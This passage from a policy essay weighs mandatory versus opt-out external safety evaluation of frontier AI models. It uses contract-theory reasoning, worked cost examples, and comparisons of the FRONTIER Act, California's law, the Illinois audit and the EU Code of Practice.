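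If the penalty depended on what internal tests had found, a developer could do something similar by dropping those tests. The promise of no further demands, which attracted landowners, would be harder to copy because an AI model's next update could make it out of date, while a forest may look much the same after ten years.

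## When is a mandate better, and what should opting out take?

Under a penalty default, a developer can still release an untested model if it accepts the penalty. Supporters of a mandate would remove that option for the most capable models. Sceptics reply that evaluation is still too crude and too expensive for a government to require.

### The case for a mandate

The main argument for a mandate, from contract theory, is that the buyer and seller of a dangerous model shouldn't decide between themselves how to handle a risk that falls on other people. Competition strengthens the case. Suppose Larkfield and a rival are about to release similar models. An outside evaluation would cost each company $5 million and be worth $15 million to it by preventing accidents and reassuring customers. But if only one company waits for an evaluation, it also loses $20 million in sales to the other. The table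 shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| | Rival hires an evaluator | Rival skips evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield hires an evaluator | Both gain 10 | Larkfield loses 10, rival gains 20 |
| Larkfield skips evaluation | Larkfield gains 20, rival loses 10 | Neither gains anything |

Larkfield is 10 better off skipping evaluation whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Both therefore skip, although each would be 10 better off if both hired an evaluator. An opt-out default wouldn't change this if companies could opt out just by submitting a short notice. A mandate would, so a company could sincerely ask for a law requiring something it wouldn't do alone. But a penalty of more than 10 would also work, so this is mainly an argument against weak defaults.

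OpenAI now asks for such a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026). The rules would include common requirements for testing and independent assessment, and cover only the handful of companies at the frontier. Lehane argued that technical work inside individual companies isn't enough, and that the industry needs shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

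Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The headline's word "audits" is misleading, because the bill's compliance audit is a separate duty. According to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), Lehane said "we can support" the independent verification organisations, which would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

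In its policy agenda, OpenAI also wants Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, that would be a full mandate for external evaluation. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the proposal also includes liability with no blanket safe harbours, and thinks it could be an acceptable bargain if the details are good.

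In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) is more suspicious and remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI would gain if one federal rule replaced several state ones, and it can afford evaluators more easily than a smaller rival. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to spare smaller companies. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying the bill to research spending avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates".

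The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reaches a similar position because it sees disclosure as weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California's law may catch only fairly egregious violations. An attorney general who reads a developer's summary of its own tests has little to check it against.

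### The case for choice

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, has been more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) takes no explicit position on a mandate, but it describes outside assessment as something developers, including OpenAI, use "where appropriate", choosing the timing and depth themselves. A targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from independent tests.

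The Forum gives several reasons for caution. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Assessors have no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, and they design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Even repeating a developer's own test can be difficult, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and the full procedure may reveal company secrets. Repeating a test thoroughly also takes a lot of time and computing power.

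Immature methods make box-ticking more likely. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a hacking exercise may measure only skill at puzzles, and a biology test may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. If a law prescribed either test, a developer could pass it without anyone learning whether its model was dangerous. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) objects more broadly to California's new law on verification organisations. He writes that it is uncertain whether AI oversight is feasible and how much it would cost, and that laws like this one go out of date almost immediately.

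The same objections apply to the Illinois audit, although only five legislators voted against it and OpenAI supported it. Box-ticking may be a greater danger there, because the auditor checks a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The legislature made one concession to the shortage of expertise by starting the audits in 2028, which, as MultiState points out, gives the field roughly a year and a half to prepare.

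Of the objections to a mandate, security is the hardest to answer. The Forum wants external evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and to receive only what they need. Under a strict mandate, a developer might have to give an unfiltered model to an evaluator with weak security because no other evaluator was available.

Most of these objections are about how outsiders should test, and a mandate can leave much of that open. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a verifier would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. The objections justify letting a developer decline testing altogether only where the test would do more harm than good,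 for example by leaking something dangerous or by falsely reassuring people.

### Should California gather evidence first?

In their November 2026 analysis of California's law, Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may expose the public to serious harm. California takes a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues see this as a first step, and want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and use what it learns to write better rules later.

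The phrase comes from an expert report on frontier AI policy written for California. As ARI points out, the report also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". It used the tobacco industry to show how companies can mislead the public despite the available evidence, and concluded that someone independent has to check the industry's claims. California's law relies more on trust than on verification, since a developer can comply without letting any outsider test its model.

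Whether to delay a mandate depends on what can be learned in the meantime. California will learn how often developers use outside evaluators and what they report about their own tests. It will learn much less about the models that no outsider examines, where a mandate would matter most.

### Three developers, three rules

A mandate is easier to justify for kinds of models that are more likely to be risky. In an earlier example, an evaluation cost $2 million and, if the model was risky, led to a repair that prevented $50 million of harm. Testing every model of a given kind is then worthwhile if more than one in 25 is risky. If developers' repairs prevented only half of the harm that evaluators found, more than two in 25 would have to be risky.

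A leading developer whose new model is clearly more capable than anything outsiders have tested should face a mandate. Nobody has experience with a model like this, so it would be hard to argue that the chance of a serious problem is below one in 25. The developer also has the most to gain from an early launch and can most easily afford a penalty. A penalty default would reveal little of use, because the regulator would want this model tested whatever the developer chose. The mandate should cover internal use as well as release, as the FRONTIER Act's verification duty would.

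The main difficulty is that evaluators' methods are least proven on the newest models, so evaluators should have to report what they could not test.

An opt-out default suits a smaller model that closely resembles one outsiders have already tested. If fewer than one in 25 such models is risky, a mandate would cost more than it saved, and it would take evaluators away from flagship models. The developer should still have to demonstrate the resemblance, because a small model can score lower than its parent on general benchmarks and still be better at one dangerous task it was trained on. Resemblance to a tested model is also weaker evidence of safety when the tested model barely passed.

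An open-weight developer abroad may have no staff or assets that a regulator can reach. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put models on the European market, but a fine deters a company only if a government can collect it. Published weights, however, give evaluators white-box access without the developer's help, so a public institute could do most of the evaluation itself.

The best rule in that case would require domestic cloud companies to wait for the institute's result before hosting the model, and public bodies to wait before buying it, unless the developer had let a recognised evaluator test it before release. This is a penalty default for a developer that wants foreign customers from the first day. American states could still apply the part on public purchasing if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the bill would preserve their procurement rules, according to the Office of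 Rep. Lori Trahan.

Lehane warns that frontier safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed. A rule based on capability would address this concern, because hosts could offer a model well behind the tested ones without waiting. But the rule wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a dangerous model on the day it appears, which only the developer or the developer's government could prevent.

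### When a mandate is only a price

A mandate changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Suppose a state made external evaluation compulsory but used the fines in the Illinois law, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If an evaluation cost a developer $5 million, mostly in delay, a developer that cared only about money would skip it every time and pay the fine. The mandate would in effect be a penalty default, with a penalty too small to make even a safe developer volunteer.

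The fine is only partly a price for opting out, because breaking the law has other consequences. Customers and insurers may object, and a court may later treat the breach as evidence of carelessness. But a developer will discount a fine that it may never have to pay. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the government will impose it, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of $4 million.

The FRONTIER Act would make it much harder for developers to treat fines as the price of skipping evaluation. Its fines run to $1 million a day, so a breach could cost more than the evaluation within a week. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. If a legislature is unwilling to go that far, it may do better to charge an explicit fee for opting out. A developer's costs would be the same, but it would have to file a notice, so the regulator would know which models had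 gone untested.

### What makes a good altering rule?

Lawmakers usually want to make it easy to replace a default in a contract, since both parties have agreed to the change. Ayres gives two reasons to make it harder. One is the risk of error, because people may give up a protection without noticing, or a court may misread what they agreed. American sales law, for instance, lets a seller exclude the implied promise that goods are of ordinary quality with a clause that uses the word "merchantability". Including the word gives the buyer a chance to notice the exclusion.

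The other reason is harm to outsiders that isn't serious enough to justify a mandate. A sticky default is then worthwhile if the opt-outs it still allows do more good than harm overall. On the figures above, an opt-out from evaluation would meet this test if fewer than one in 25 exempted models were risky.

Paperwork alone won't stop developers with risky models from opting out, because a company with billions in revenue can fill in any form. Requiring evidence of safety is a better obstacle, because a developer with a safe model can usually produce it easily, while one with a risky model would have to lie or hide something.

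Ayres also asks whether one party can opt out of a default without the other parties' consent. Some American states let a single participant in a phone call record it, while others require everyone's consent. The people at risk from an AI model can't consent individually, so a regulator has to decide on their behalf.

He also asks whether people can change the altering rule itself. Microsoft Outlook used to require users to confirm before opening an attachment, but they could turn that prompt off permanently. A developer should not have a similar option, because it could then file one notice to cover every model it ever makes.

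Ayres proposes "altering penalties" for people who opt out of a default in a way the law disfavours. A developer that omitted a bad result from its opt-out request could lose the exemption and pay the full penalty for releasing an untested model.

### An opt-out procedure for a frontier model

Suppose Larkfield wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship without a new outside biology test. The regulator should decide whether to allow this, though it need not study every request in depth. If the evaluator that tested the flagship confirms that the two models are similar enough, the exemption could take effect after ten business days unless the regulator objects. Any other request should need explicit approval, so that an overworked regulator can't let a new flagship through by failing to respond.

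As evidence, Larkfield would submit an outside evaluator's report from the past year on the flagship, the results of the same biology tests on both models, and a list of changes in training, tools, safeguards and access. It would also submit all its other biology results, including the bad ones, and any written objections from its staff. A named senior employee would sign the request. If the flagship had only just passed and one of Larkfield's teams still thought the tests were too easy, the regulator should refuse. If the flagship had passed comfortably and the small model scored well below it, the regulator should approve the request quickly.

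Larkfield would then publish its reasons in a notice that names the risk, the flagship and its evaluator, and gives the results in broad terms. The FRONTIER Act's rule for secrets could be used here. It lets a developer redact sensitive passages in its reports on new models, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions, send the government the full text and keep the redacted information for at least five years.

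The exemption would cover one model and one risk for six months. The bill requires verifiers to report at least every six months, and much can change in that time, including what users have learned to do with the model. Larkfield could renew the exemption with new evidence.

Some events should end it sooner:

- Larkfield makes a significant change to the model or to how people can use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new option to fine-tune a model can count as a substantial modification, and so can the release of its weights, even if the model itself stays the same.
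- The model is involved in a serious incident.
- New evidence undermines the report on the flagship. The bill gives a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the same deadline would work here.
- Larkfield's request turns out to have been false or incomplete.

Larkfield would then have to admit an evaluator and, until the results came in, protect the model as if it had failed the biology test. A developer could not protect a model this way once people had downloaded its weights, so it should have to get a frontier model evaluated before publishing the weights.

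The regulator could also have evaluators test a random fifth of the exempt models, or six a year if there were 30 exemptions. Even if one exempt model in four were risky and the tests never missed a problem, all six would have an 18% chance of coming back clean. So for the first few years, the checks would deter false requests better than they would measure how many exempt models are risky.

The European Code's two exits differ from this procedure in several ways.

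| | Procedure above | Code: similarly safe model | Code: no evaluator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator, which can let a request pass if the flagship's evaluator supports it | The signatory | The signatory |
| Evidence | An outsider's test of the flagship, all results for the risk, changes and staff objections | A comparison with a reference model that no outsider need have tested | An early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days |
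| Reasons | A public notice, with the full file for the regulator | A justification to the AI Office | A justification to the AI Office |
| How long | Six months | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| What ends it | A significant change, a serious incident, new evidence or a false request | The reference model no longer qualifies, and the signatory has six months to replace it or do the work | No date for a later test |

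The Code's opt-outs are faster than the procedure above and need fewer officials. The procedure should also adopt the Code's rule that a signatory in doubt must leave a wide safety margin. The main weakness of the Code's opt-outs is that the reference model is untested. Requiring one outside test at the start of each model family would largely fix this and add little burden.

The Code is also too generous to a developer that can't find an evaluator. A shortage of evaluators is a reason to delay a test, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. The regulator could instead postpone the evaluation to a fixed date and require stronger safeguards until then.

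### Mixing mandates and defaults

A government could combine all three rules, with a mandate for large jumps in capability, an opt-out default for close relatives of tested models, and public testing for foreign open-weight models. It would need a clear boundary between a large jump and a close relative. To draw it, the regulator could run a published set of tests and compare each new model's results with those of the best model that outsiders have examined, even if the developer has released several others since.

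The mandatory part should also require developers to respond to what evaluators find. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it will make the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. External evaluation could use the same timetable, as long as the developer doesn't release the model until the evaluator accepts the plan.

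A mandate for a basic evaluation can also be combined with a penalty default for a deeper one. Suppose every flagship must have the basic evaluation, and the developer can then choose a deeper one in which evaluators work inside the company for several months. The deeper evaluation costs the developer $10 million and would catch eight in ten of the risky models that passed the basic one. Repairs and delay after a bad result cost another $60 million. A developer that knows its model is safe would therefore expect to pay $10 million, and one that knows its model is risky would expect to pay $58 million. If developers that declined the deeper evaluation had to add safeguards costing $30 million, only the developer of the risky model would decline.

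Every flagship would then undergo the basic test, which would protect the public. If developers had a fair idea of how risky their models were, the regulator would also learn something from each developer's choice. The extra safeguards would apply to the risky model while the regulator arranged its own test.

Governments can also change the mix over time. California has started with light rules and could tighten them as evidence comes in. The British audit reform instead loosened a strict rule, and credit raters could learn from companies' choices partly because the law had previously required every company to have the same kind of check. A government that followed the British example would require evaluations of all flagships for a few years, then let developers opt out for any risk where outside evaluators had rarely found anything that the developers' own tests had missed. Starting strictly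 would strain the supply of evaluators, but developers release only a few dozen flagships a year, and the government would have results for all of them when it decided which requirements to relax.
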